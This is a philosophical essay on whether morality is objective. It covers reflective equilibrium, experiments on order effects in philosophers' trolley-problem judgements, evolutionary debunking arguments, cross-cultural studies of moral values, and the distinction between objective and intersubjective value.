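Measurements pass the test. If one person says that a table is 180 centimetres long and another says 183, we know before investigating that somebody misread the tape or the tape had stretched. (If they differ only about whether the table is "long", neither need be mistaken, because "long" is vague.) Jokes fail the test because a man who doesn't laugh may have missed the pun, but he may also have understood it perfectly and found it flat, which shows a different sense of humour and not a lack of knowledge.

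Suppose two people disagree about whether it is wrong for a farmer to kill a healthy pig painlessly for meat. Real disputes of this kind often involve many failings. One person may know nothing about pigs, may not have noticed that her principle would also permit killing infants, or may be biased by her liking for bacon. If the two still disagree once all such failings are removed, a realist can insist that one of them is failing to see that the pig's life matters. But this only repeats that one of them is wrong, and judgements about comedy would meet the criterion in the same way, since anyone who doesn't laugh at a funny joke has failed to detect its funniness. For the criterion to distinguish morality from comedy, we must be able to identify the failing without first deciding who is right about the pig. Nobody has shown that every moral dispute must involve such a failing, or that some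 do not.

Moral disputes could also pass the test if both sides are at fault. Two people arguing about the birds of two thousand years ago are both at fault, because neither has any evidence. Perhaps the two who disagree about the pig are at fault in the same way, and ought to suspend judgement. Ethics would then have cognitive command, but with a serious drawback, because neither of them would know whether killing the pig is wrong.

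### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, named by the American philosopher John Rawls, is the nearest thing moral philosophy has to a shared procedure. A person begins with her considered judgements about particular cases, leaving out any she made in anger, in haste or out of self-interest, and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until no conflicts remain. In a wider version, she must also fit her moral views to what she believes about psychology, society and rival moral theories.

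The usual examples are the trolley problems. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy man in front of it. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, and many of them think it is fine to divert the boxcar. The doctrine of double effect would reconcile these verdicts, because it holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect of bringing it about. The man's death in Push is a means of stopping the boxcar, while the death in Switch is a side effect of diverting it.

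But other equilibria are possible. Someone who feels sure of both verdicts may adopt the doctrine. Someone who is surer that the two cases are alike will condemn the switch if they are also surer that pushing is wrong, or favour pushing if they are surer that five lives outweigh one. All of them can follow the procedure correctly. The standard objection to reflective equilibrium as a way of finding moral truths is that people who start with different judgements, or with different confidence in the same judgements, can reach different conclusions and can't use the procedure to work out who went wrong.

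Defenders rightly reply that scientists also adjust their theories and observations to fit each other, but the limewater turns cloudy whatever adjustments they make. A moral thinker can always test her judgements against new cases, but she has to judge those cases herself. Defenders may also hope that people with different starting points would come to agree if they considered enough cases and arguments. Surveys and cross-cultural research can help show whether they would.

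Some constructivists accept the result. Kantymir describes Sharon Street as holding that moral truth is whatever follows from all of a person's normative commitments in reflective equilibrium. Reaching reflective equilibrium then can't lead anyone away from the truth, because it determines what the truth is. But if two people reach different equilibria, each has checked only what follows from their own commitments, not the other's claim.

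### Do ethicists give steadier answers?

Reflective equilibrium also needs stable judgements, but even professional philosophers' judgements about cases they teach every year can depend on the order in which they see the cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. The order affected each group's judgements by about the same amount. When philosophers saw Switch first, 54% of them rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad. When they saw Push first, 73% did. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 50% and 75% for the 91 respondents who had a philosophy doctorate and worked on ethics.

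The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. In Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, one of the experimenters reports that, of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck, the gap widened, with 70% endorsing the doctrine in one group and 28% in the other. All these philosophers had read the same scenarios by the time they answered. If the result is right, the order in which a person first meets two cases can affect which equilibrium she reaches.

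The two researchers then tried to make the effect go away. For Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering, with instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case. Some saw a third scenario, Drop, in place of Push, in which a lever drops the victim in front of the boxcar. Everyone rated the actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The results for all participants together were these:

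| | Switch shown first | Switch shown second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average badness of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Average badness of Drop | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.31 |
| Average badness of Push | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% | |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% | |

(The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

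The order effects were about the same size in philosophers as in other academics, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference. People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but order affected their answers just as much. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

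The same participants also chose between two responses to a deadly disease or a nuclear accident. One was certain to save a given number of people, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "die", and 32% chose it when they were described by how many would "be saved". Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

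The earlier finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of the double effect did not replicate. This time 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the original experiment, too few for a proper comparison. So there is good evidence that order affects what philosophers think about cases, but only weak evidence that it affects their principles.

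Later work supports a similar picture, with some corrections. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a preregistered test of ethicists and laypeople for five other biases. Overall, the manipulations affected both groups. The effect was smaller in the ethicists, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individually, only the wording of a gamble with lives clearly affected the ethicists' judgments. Laypeople also agreed more readily that a man should divert a shark when the question mentioned the five swimmers he would save and not the fisherman he would kill. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had earlier reported that philosophers judge differently depending on whether they imagine themselves as the agent or as an observer, but that result was probably a false positive.

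*Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) suggests that framing effects may arise because people have stable intuitions that contradict one another, as when a visual illusion persists after we know that it is one. This might explain why framing effects have survived, while findings that trivial surroundings, such as a dirty desk, could transform people's moral judgements have not held up. The order effects may work in a similar way. A person may firmly believe that pushing the man is wrong, fairly firmly believe that flipping the switch is all right, and also feel that the cases are alike. If she meets Push first, she gives up her view of the switch to stay consistent. The table fits this reading, because the rating of Switch moved by a whole point and the rating of Push hardly moved.

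Even on this reading, her intuitions can't all be correct. But philosophers chose the trolley cases because they give people conflicting intuitions, so these cases don't show that judgements about torturing a child for fun are equally fragile. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends thought experiments against sceptics, arguing that expertise with them depends on how a person considers the scenarios. Questionnaires do leave out much of what philosophers do, such as comparing dozens of cases over several years while colleagues raise objections. But this defence would be stronger if somebody had measured whether this practice works.

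The experiments also show that we can detect some moral mistakes. Nobody thinks flipping a switch becomes worse because someone has just read about a footbridge. If two people's verdicts differ only because they read the cases in a different order, at least one of them is responding to something irrelevant, and we can tell this without knowing whether flipping the switch is wrong.

### Judgements with an evolutionary history

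A judgement can be steady and widespread for reasons that have nothing to do with its being true. Street built an argument on this in 2006, which she called a Darwinian dilemma for realists. She begins from the claim that natural selection has had a large influence on what people value. Ancestors who thought they had reason to look after their children and return favours left more descendants than those who didn't. She then asks robust realists how the influence of selection is related to the moral truths they believe in:

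- If there is no relation, then selection has pushed our judgements about without regard to the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if many of them were correct.
- If there is a relation, presumably our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a simpler one. People who looked after their children had more surviving children, whether or not looking after them was right.

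Street concludes that we should reject robust realism, and that what is valuable depends on what creatures value. Her argument does not rule out moral truths that depend on valuing in this way.

She illustrates the coincidence with judgements that evolved creatures could have made, for example that plants are worth more than humans or that a thing being purple is a reason to scream at it. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, quantifies the threat: if *n* parties all contradict one another and we have no special reason to trust ourselves, the chance that we are right is at most 1 in *n*.

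The best-known answer is the third-factor reply, which David Enoch gave in 2011. It goes roughly like this:

1. Survival, or something closely connected with it such as cooperation, is good, whatever anyone thinks.
2. Selection inclined our ancestors to believe that survival and cooperation are good, because those who believed it tended to survive.
3. So our moral beliefs tend to match the moral truths, although the truths did not cause the beliefs.

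Two clocks can agree in the same way, without affecting each other, because one clockmaker set them both. In the moral case, the third factor that explains the agreement is survival, which selection favours and which also happens to be good.

The obvious objection is that step 1 is itself a moral claim. Creatures that evolved to value plants above everything could assume that flourishing plants are the highest good, and then conclude that their moral judgments are reliable. Everyone in Street's lottery can use the same reasoning to conclude that they hold the winning ticket. Enoch's defenders can answer that we can't vindicate any of our basic faculties without relying on it somewhere, just as we have to use our eyes to check our eyesight against an optician's chart.

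I think this answer is right, but it doesn't help different people check the same moral claim. If morality is roughly as we believe it to be, the third-factor reply explains how we could have come to know it, so a realist can consistently believe in evolution. But the reply gives someone who doubts step 1 no way to test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Justin Clarke-Doane and Katia Vavova the point that evolution also gave us the abilities we use in abstract physics and mathematics. This point doesn't help with checking either. Having evolved doesn't make an ability untrustworthy, but physicists can correct theirs by experiment, and mathematicians can at least check each other's proofs.

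Dogramaci disputes the lottery analogy. The moral beliefs of Street's imagined creatures are false only if they contradict ours, which requires the creatures to share our moral concepts. It is not obvious that they do. On some theories of meaning, a group's concepts apply, within limits, to whatever makes most of the group's beliefs true. Creatures who call infanticide "laudable" might then have a different concept, and their history, like ours, would have almost guaranteed that they were mostly right in their own terms. Dogramaci uses this to defend realism. But if he is right about very different communities, they are not disagreeing about the same moral claim, so they have no shared claim to check.

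### From "nobody can check it" to "it isn't true"

Suppose that no method could settle moral disputes between people who start from different moral judgements. This would cast doubt on moral knowledge. But, as with the ancient birds, it would not show that there is no truth to know without another premise.

Ayer's verification principle would supply it, but the principle has failed for reasons unrelated to ethics. Harman's comparison suggests a more modest rule, that we should believe only in facts that help to explain what we observe. This rule may justify withholding belief in moral facts, but concluding that there are none takes a further step. The rule also seems to fail its own test, since we don't need the claim that we *should* believe only in explanatory facts to explain any observation. A constructivist can argue more directly that if a moral truth is only what a certain procedure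 would deliver, there is no moral truth where the procedure delivers nothing. Robust realists reject this account of moral truth, so it can't be used against them without a separate argument.

Someone may know that a claim is true even if nobody else can check it. A woman who alone saw a thief's face may know who he was but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Some philosophers think that a person in agony knows in a similar way that agony is bad. But other people can test the witness's eyesight on things they can see too, which gives them one reason to believe her about the thief. A person who claims to see a moral truth that others miss would need a comparable track record, and others would have to be able to recognise it as one without already sharing her moral views.

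## Do people agree about morality, and would they if they knew more?

Besides the argument from queerness, Mackie had an argument from disagreement. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between classes within one society. In a passage that Dogramaci quotes, Mackie compares two explanations for this. The codes may "reflect ways of life", or they may express perceptions of objective values, "most of them seriously inadequate and badly distorted". He thought the first explained the variation more readily. His example was that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living that way because they first noticed that it was right.

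The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes vary a great deal.
2. If the codes were attempts to perceive the same objective values, most of them would have to be badly mistaken, because codes that contradict one another can't all be right.
3. If the codes grew out of different ways of life, we would expect them to vary.
4. So the variation gives us some reason to think that people are not perceiving objective values.

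Mackie knew that people also disagree about objective facts. He said scientists disagree when thin evidence forces them to speculate, but he found it implausible that a monogamist and a polygamist are likewise speculating about the same thing. His argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a realist can answer it by explaining moral disagreement better.

### Disagreements that facts would settle

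The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways that moral realists explain moral disagreement. Some realists think that most moral disputes arise between people who share moral principles but disagree about non-moral facts. Two voters who both want fewer murders may disagree about hanging because only one of them thinks that it deters murderers. Other realists blame emotion and self-interest. A slave owner, for example, has a motive for thinking that slavery is permissible. Others suggest that the two sides are talking about different things and that both may be right. Realists often combine these explanations.

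Actual disagreement is therefore weak evidence against objective values. Mackie's argument would be much stronger if people still disagreed when they all knew the facts, reasoned clearly and had nothing to gain. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody knows all the facts.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, found what may be close to a moral disagreement that doesn't depend on a factual one. Hopi children sometimes tied small birds to a string and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and according to one of his informants nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for it, but did not find one. He concluded that the Hopi probably differed from his own readers in their basic attitude to animal suffering.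 Critics reply that an outsider can easily miss a belief that people never state. One case can't settle much, but this is the kind of evidence Mackie needs.

### Seven values in sixty societies

John Locke claimed in 1690 that almost every moral principle is slighted or condemned by some whole society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a conflicting claim. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

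The data came from a large archive of ethnographies and covered 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms and looked for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They found 962 signs, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that nobody intimidated him. Even there, seven other paragraphs showed people approving of respect for property.

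So Locke was probably wrong about these seven behaviours. The records for the average society mentioned only 4.4 of them, and the records for just nine societies mentioned fairness in dividing resources. But ethnographers hadn't been looking for these values and may not have written them down.

The agreement is shallower than it looks from the numbers, though, because the coding rules made it easy to find. The mere phrase "property rights" counted as approval of respecting property. Reciprocity covered both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise. Curry and colleagues also mention that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own other people. Two societies that disagreed about slavery could therefore both count as valuing property.

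The theory is also hard to refute because it allows for people to condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the theft on Chuuk in a similar way, arguing that admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property.

Much of morality may also lie outside the seven categories. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and about what happens to the dead. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the Indian norm against killing cows, which they say people have followed even when starving. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting the role of disgust in moral reactions. Curry and colleagues reply that cooperation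 may yet explain many of these cases. But none of the seven categories deals with kindness to animals, so although the Hopi are one of the 60 societies, the survey had no place to record what their children did to birds.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, therefore tried to cover the rest of the archive by machine. They compiled lists of words and phrases associated with each value, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness. A program then counted what percentage of the words in a paragraph came from each list. It processed 9,653 paragraphs about ethics, from 256 societies. Because these included the original 60, they could compare the machine's results with the earlier readings. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each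 value:

| Value | Read by hand, 60 societies | Machine, same 60 societies | Machine, other 196 societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Of the paragraphs that people had already read, 138 expressed a family value, but the program picked out 579, and only 110 of those were correct. Overcounting explains only part of the rise in bravery, because the program's list also covered generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so the true figures for the other 196 societies should resemble those for the 60. This inference is reasonable and suggests that the original sample was not unusual, but it is much weaker evidence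 than a separate finding about all 256 societies would be.

A word count also can't show whether a passage praises something or reports that people don't value it. One passage the machine picked out reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. In other passages, Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encourage their children to steal. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show values competing with each other. This seems right for the cattle raiders, who probably disapprove of theft among themselves. It is less convincing for the San, who don't seem to admire fighters, although they may well admire other kinds of courage.

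### Agreeing on values and disagreeing on what to do

The philosopher David Wong, who also commented on the 2019 study, notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Both valued family loyalty and justice, so they could have agreed on every item in the survey and still given the son opposite advice.

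The difficulty is that calling something good only says that it counts in favour of an action. It doesn't say how much it counts. If one society gives loyalty a weight of 3 and justice a weight of 2, and another reverses the weights, they agree that both are good and disagree whenever the two conflict. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 different orders, all of them compatible with complete agreement that the seven are good. (Even this understates the possibilities, because the ranking may depend on how much is at stake.)

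Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies resolved such conflicts. They found 18 passages in which the values clashed and neither was treated as bad, nine of them about family against group. They had the impression that societies differed over whether family or group came first, and over whether a duty of revenge outweighed keeping the peace. People within a single society can also be torn, as in Montenegro, where, according to one ethnographer, people badly wanted feuds to end but also deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge.

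People can agree on a value and still disagree about what it requires. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other, and both then judged two ways of dividing the earnings. Each player thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The one who had worked more favoured dividing the earnings in proportion to work, and the other favoured dividing them equally.

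An online experiment called the Moral Machine made people choose between values by showing them a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and asking which group it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports on 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

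According to MIT News, the researchers also compared the 130 countries that supplied at least 100 responses each, and found that they fell into western, eastern and southern clusters. Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) places North America and much of Europe in the western cluster, Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia in the eastern, and Latin America and France in the southern. People in the southern cluster favoured the young more strongly than people in the eastern one. By contrast, age, education, income and politics made no marked difference among the 491,921 people who gave these details.

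These results show more agreement than Mackie's argument might lead us to expect, but they also show that people weigh the same considerations differently. The participants were volunteers with internet access, most of them young, male and educated. Their choices may not express moral judgements, because someone forced to choose a victim can choose the old man without thinking it would be wrong to spare him. In 2017 a German government commission recommended that cars should never choose victims by age. This conflicts with the popular preference, and collecting more responses would not show which view is right.

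The differences between countries correlated with their institutions and cultural traits, as we would expect if Mackie is right that moral codes reflect ways of life. But a realist can say that good institutions help people see moral truths and bad ones distort their judgement. She would then need a way to tell which institutions are good without relying on the judgements in dispute.

### Do people think that morality is objective?

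People who agree that stealing is wrong may still disagree about whether it is objectively wrong. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about this in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. About 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The question did not define realism, so some constructivists may have counted themselves as realists.

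The same philosophers divided fairly evenly between consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Most of them think there are moral truths, but they disagree about what the most general ones are. Their support for realism is some evidence for it, since they know the arguments. It is weaker evidence than agreement among so many people would usually be, because they mostly learned the same arguments from one another, and people who already believe in moral truth may be more likely to study ethics.

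The opinions of people outside philosophy also matter, because Brink's claim that people start out as realists is supposed to put the burden of proof on the anti-realist. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested a similar claim in 2008. They gave American students statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes, told them that another person disagreed, and asked whether that person was mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. The students treated the moral statements as almost as objective as the factual ones, and as much more objective than matters of taste. But their answers depended on the issue. They were far more likely to say the other person was mistaken when that person approved of firing into a crowded street than when the disagreement was about abortion.

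Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright got a different result in 2020, using a design meant to be less ambiguous. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends on both their own moral beliefs and the dominant beliefs in their culture.

Lance Bush and David Moss argued, also in 2020, that most participants in such studies don't interpret the questions as the researchers intend. Someone who says that two people can disagree about abortion without either being mistaken may be expressing a view about objectivity, namely that abortion is right relative to one standard and wrong relative to another. But she may only mean that the two have different circumstances in mind, that nobody can be sure who is right, or that it would be rude to call a stranger mistaken.

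Asking people directly whether they are realists doesn't avoid the problem. In *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area*, Birnbaum (2025) describes putting the question to about 50 people at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. There were roughly two anti-realists for every realist. The poll was informal, and people who attend such a conference are hardly typical even of the movement. The realists were also more likely than the anti-realists to have just had the term explained to them, so the explanation may have affected their answers.

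There is therefore no good evidence that most people start out as either realists or anti-realists. If nearly everyone did believe in objective moral truths, that would show what they mean by "wrong", and Mackie already thought they meant something objective.

### Would better-informed people agree?

Some realists accept that people disagree now but predict that they would agree under better conditions. In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit predicted that people would have similar normative beliefs if everyone knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and reflected on them carefully, and was free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories lead to the same principles, and compared their supporters to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

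Parfit's realism is at some risk if his prediction is wrong. He believed that people can recognise moral truths by intuition, and he admitted that this belief would be hard to defend if people would still disagree deeply under ideal conditions.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith made moral truth depend on agreement among fully rational people. On his account, a person has normative reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He thought that when people talk about such reasons, they presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, there are no normative reasons of this kind, and moral claims are not true. For Parfit, by contrast, agreement would be a sign that people had found truths that hold anyway. Smith's account could make moral claims true for everyone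 without making them stance-independent.

Both predictions are uninformative if the ideal conditions include getting the right answer. The same problem arose in applying cognitive command to the dispute about the pig. To make a real prediction, we have to describe the conditions in a way that both sides could accept before they know the result.

Smith thought past moral arguments give grounds for optimism, since they have often ended in agreement. Slavery is probably the best example. But its defenders had money at stake and false beliefs about the people they enslaved, so it is the kind of dispute that better information and less self-interest should resolve. It is weaker evidence about the sheep thief's son, who may know all the facts and have nothing to gain.

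Professional philosophers are somewhat closer to the ideal conditions. They have known each other's arguments for decades, and it is hard to see how self-interest would lead anyone to be a deontologist, yet they remain divided. This counts against Parfit's prediction, though not decisively. He thought that non-religious ethics was still a young subject, and if he was right that the best versions of the main moral theories converge, the remaining disagreements are smaller than they look. But the disagreements would also have to shrink when philosophers turn from principles to particular cases, and philosophers still disagree about trolley problems.

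The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that rational people would come to want the same things. In a 1979 essay, he argued that deliberation starts from the motives a person already has, including her desires, loyalties and projects. She can correct these by learning facts, noticing better ways to get what she wants, or imagining an outcome more vividly. But someone with different starting motives can do all this equally well and end up wanting different things. Smith replied that full rationality also requires making one's desires more coherent and unified. This would change many people's desires, but it is not clear why it would make them more alike, since people who reach reflective equilibrium also have coherent views and can still disagree.

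Williams had a further doubt that applies even if everyone comes to agree. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that when scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the world is the way they say it is. He accepted that people might also converge on an ethical outlook, but he did not think the way things are would have guided them to it. They might have imitated one another, for example, or one culture might have conquered the rest.

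### Shared truth or shared biology?

Shared biology could also produce moral agreement, whether or not there are moral truths. People everywhere depend on their parents for years and need partners they can trust, so they probably start with similar attitudes. If they reflect on them in similar ways, they may well reach similar moral views. Nearly everyone likes sweet food for biological reasons, but we don't conclude from this that sweetness is objectively desirable.

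The theory Curry and colleagues tested is an explanation of this kind. It predicts that people everywhere will value cooperation and will rank its different forms according to their circumstances. The researchers suggest, for instance, that duties to relatives and superiors were so common in their sample because people dealt with them more often than with mobile strangers of equal status. This is close to what Mackie said about ways of life, except that it explains agreement as well as disagreement. A realist who thinks cooperation is objectively good can accept all of this and add, as Enoch does, that selection happened to favour something good, so the survey is compatible with both views.

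Societies are not independent of one another, because many share ancestors or have borrowed each other's customs. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If ten villages learned a rule from the same missionary, their agreement is no better evidence for the rule than the missionary's word. Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies that reduces this problem, but no sample of human societies can remove their common biology. The 60 societies are therefore closer to one observation than to 60 when we ask whether moral beliefs come from human nature or from access to a truth.

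A second observation would have to come from creatures with a very different history. Charles Darwin thought that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, the unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Suppose we met such creatures and exchanged facts and arguments with them for a long time. If they came to think, without pressure from us, that killing their brothers was wrong, shared biology could not explain the agreement. If they understood everything we said and still killed their brothers with a clear conscience, that would count against Parfit's prediction, unless their word for "duty" didn't express our concept.

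Without such creatures, we can look for moral beliefs that people have reached against their inherited inclinations. Many people now believe that the suffering of a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour's. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured this belief directly, and some realists take it as a sign that reasoning can lead people to moral truths. But if people evolved to sympathise with their neighbours, and also dislike drawing distinctions they can't justify, they may extend their sympathy to strangers without perceiving any moral truth. Trade and travel have also made strangers less remote.

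History could help decide between some of these explanations. If concern for strangers rises and falls with trade and security, ways of life probably explain it. If it has appeared independently in societies that lived very differently, after people considered similar arguments, and has lasted even when it required sacrifice, then Mackie's explanation looks less plausible. But even this would not rule out shared biology, since people in all those societies would have inherited the same capacity for sympathy.

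## What separates objective from intersubjective desirability?

A goal can be worth having for everyone even if its value depends on people. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993) distinguishes two views of the values that belong to everyone. According to Objective Realism, these values give everyone reasons as the sun gives everyone light, and they would exist even if no creatures could respond to them. According to Intersubjectivism, they exist for all rational agents but would not exist in a world without any.

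Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, quotes an example from G. E. Moore that separates objective from intersubjective desirability. It involves two worlds, one beautiful and one ugly, that no human being has ever seen or could ever see. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. An Intersubjectivist may also prefer it while imagining it, but she has to say that it is no better than the ugly one, because there is nobody for whom it would be better.

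### Discovering a value or making one

According to Objective Realism, as Korsgaard describes it, a person comes to value something by noticing that it is valuable. According to Intersubjectivism, people begin with their own interests, which become values for others when people take up each other's ends.

Chocolate is an easy case for Intersubjectivism. It is valuable to us because we like it, and it would be odd to say that our taste buds detect a value it has independently of our liking it. People are more inclined to say that a sunset's beauty is really there and that anyone who feels nothing is missing something. An Intersubjectivist has to say that a sunset's value also comes from our liking it, though in a more complicated way.

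Wanting something isn't enough to make it a value for others. Korsgaard imagines wanting a statue of herself to stand on her university's campus after her death. Her desire gives nobody else a reason to put it up, and she doubts that it gives even her one. A mountaineer, by contrast, can explain what she gets from climbing, such as the views and the struggle to overcome fear. Her listeners can then see that her goal comes from a capacity they share, the capacity to find things interesting. Some of them may take up climbing. Korsgaard says that the value works as if it were objective among those who do, and that people who share an ambition form communities whose members have obligations to one another.

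Suppose the mountaineer's car breaks down on the way to the mountain. In Korsgaard's account, an Objective Realist will help her only if he first sees that climbing is worthwhile, whereas an Intersubjectivist will help because climbing matters to her and she is a person. Korsgaard considers the realist's attitude morally wrong as well as theoretically mistaken. This seems unfair to realists, who can hold that it is objectively good for people to succeed in harmless projects, and can help her for that reason even if they see no value in climbing.

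The two views also differ on whether value can be added across people. An Intersubjectivist naturally thinks that whatever is good is good *for* someone. My happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but the sum is good for nobody, so Korsgaard denies that it is a value. An Objective Realist who thinks that happiness is good in itself can say that two people's happiness is better than one's. Korsgaard describes an odd theory on which only keeping promises has value. If value can be added across people, then on this theory you should break your promise whenever that would cause five other people to keep theirs.

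She admits that these associations are not strict. An Intersubjectivist could add values across people, and an Objective Realist could refuse to. So an argument against adding values across people is not, by itself, an argument against objective value.

She prefers Intersubjectivism mainly because it assumes less. She thinks people believe in objective values because they are already confident that what they care about is not groundless, and that objective values therefore can't explain that confidence. But people were confident that tables existed before they had any theory of matter, and the tables help explain that confidence. So her objection works only if moral facts, unlike tables, play no part in producing our beliefs about them, a question on which Harman and Sturgeon disagreed.

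### Whose attitudes?

Sayre-McCord classifies claims by their truth conditions, that is, what would have to be the case for them to be true. Truth conditions are subjectivist if they refer essentially to some individual, as with "Tom is in pain". They are intersubjectivist if they refer to the conventions, practices or capacities of a group, as with "bishops move diagonally" or "parking here is illegal". They are objectivist if they need not mention people at all, as with "there are electrons".

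Claims of all three kinds can be literally true. Nobody thinks that pains are unreal because they are in the mind, or that laws are unreal because people made them. Realism in Sayre-McCord's minimal sense only requires that some of the claims in question be literally true, so a moral realist could give moral claims any of the three kinds of truth condition. He finds examples of each:

- **Subjectivist.** Thomas Hobbes thought that people always use "good" in relation to themselves. R. B. Perry thought that a thing is valuable if anyone at all takes an interest in it. Roderick Firth thought that moral truth depends on how an ideal observer would react.
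- **Intersubjectivist.** The anthropologist Ruth Benedict held that "morally good" means the same as "habitual", so that morality is whatever habits a society approves of. Rawls looked instead to what people would agree to under idealised conditions.
- **Objectivist.** Moore and W. D. Ross held that goodness doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes or conventions.

To support realism, though, an account also has to capture what people mean. Benedict's account fails a test Ayer used against similar definitions, because people can say without contradiction that their society approves of something wrong. It would also let a survey of local habits settle moral questions. Sayre-McCord thinks that no simple subjectivist or intersubjectivist account gets the meaning right, and that such accounts therefore usually amount to anti-realism in ethics, but he leaves room for more sophisticated versions.

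### For whom?

Sayre-McCord classifies claims by whose attitudes, if anyone's, make them true. This leaves open for whom a goal is desirable. On Perry's view, one person's interest in a thing is enough to make it valuable without qualification. Korsgaard remarks that if all such interests gave everyone else reasons, then "every desire would be an act of legislation" for the whole human race. In that case, one person's attitude would make a goal valuable for everyone.

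When people call a goal objectively desirable, they may have in mind either its ground or its scope. The scope is easier to see with quantifiers. Let D(x, G) mean that the goal G is worth having for its own sake for the agent x. Then there are at least three claims to distinguish:

1. D(a, G), where a is one particular agent.
2. For every x in community C, D(x, G).
3. For every possible rational agent x, D(x, G).

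Each of these could hold because of somebody's attitudes or regardless of them, which gives six combinations:

| Worth having for whom? | Because of attitudes, relations or procedures | Whatever anyone's attitudes |
|---|---|---|
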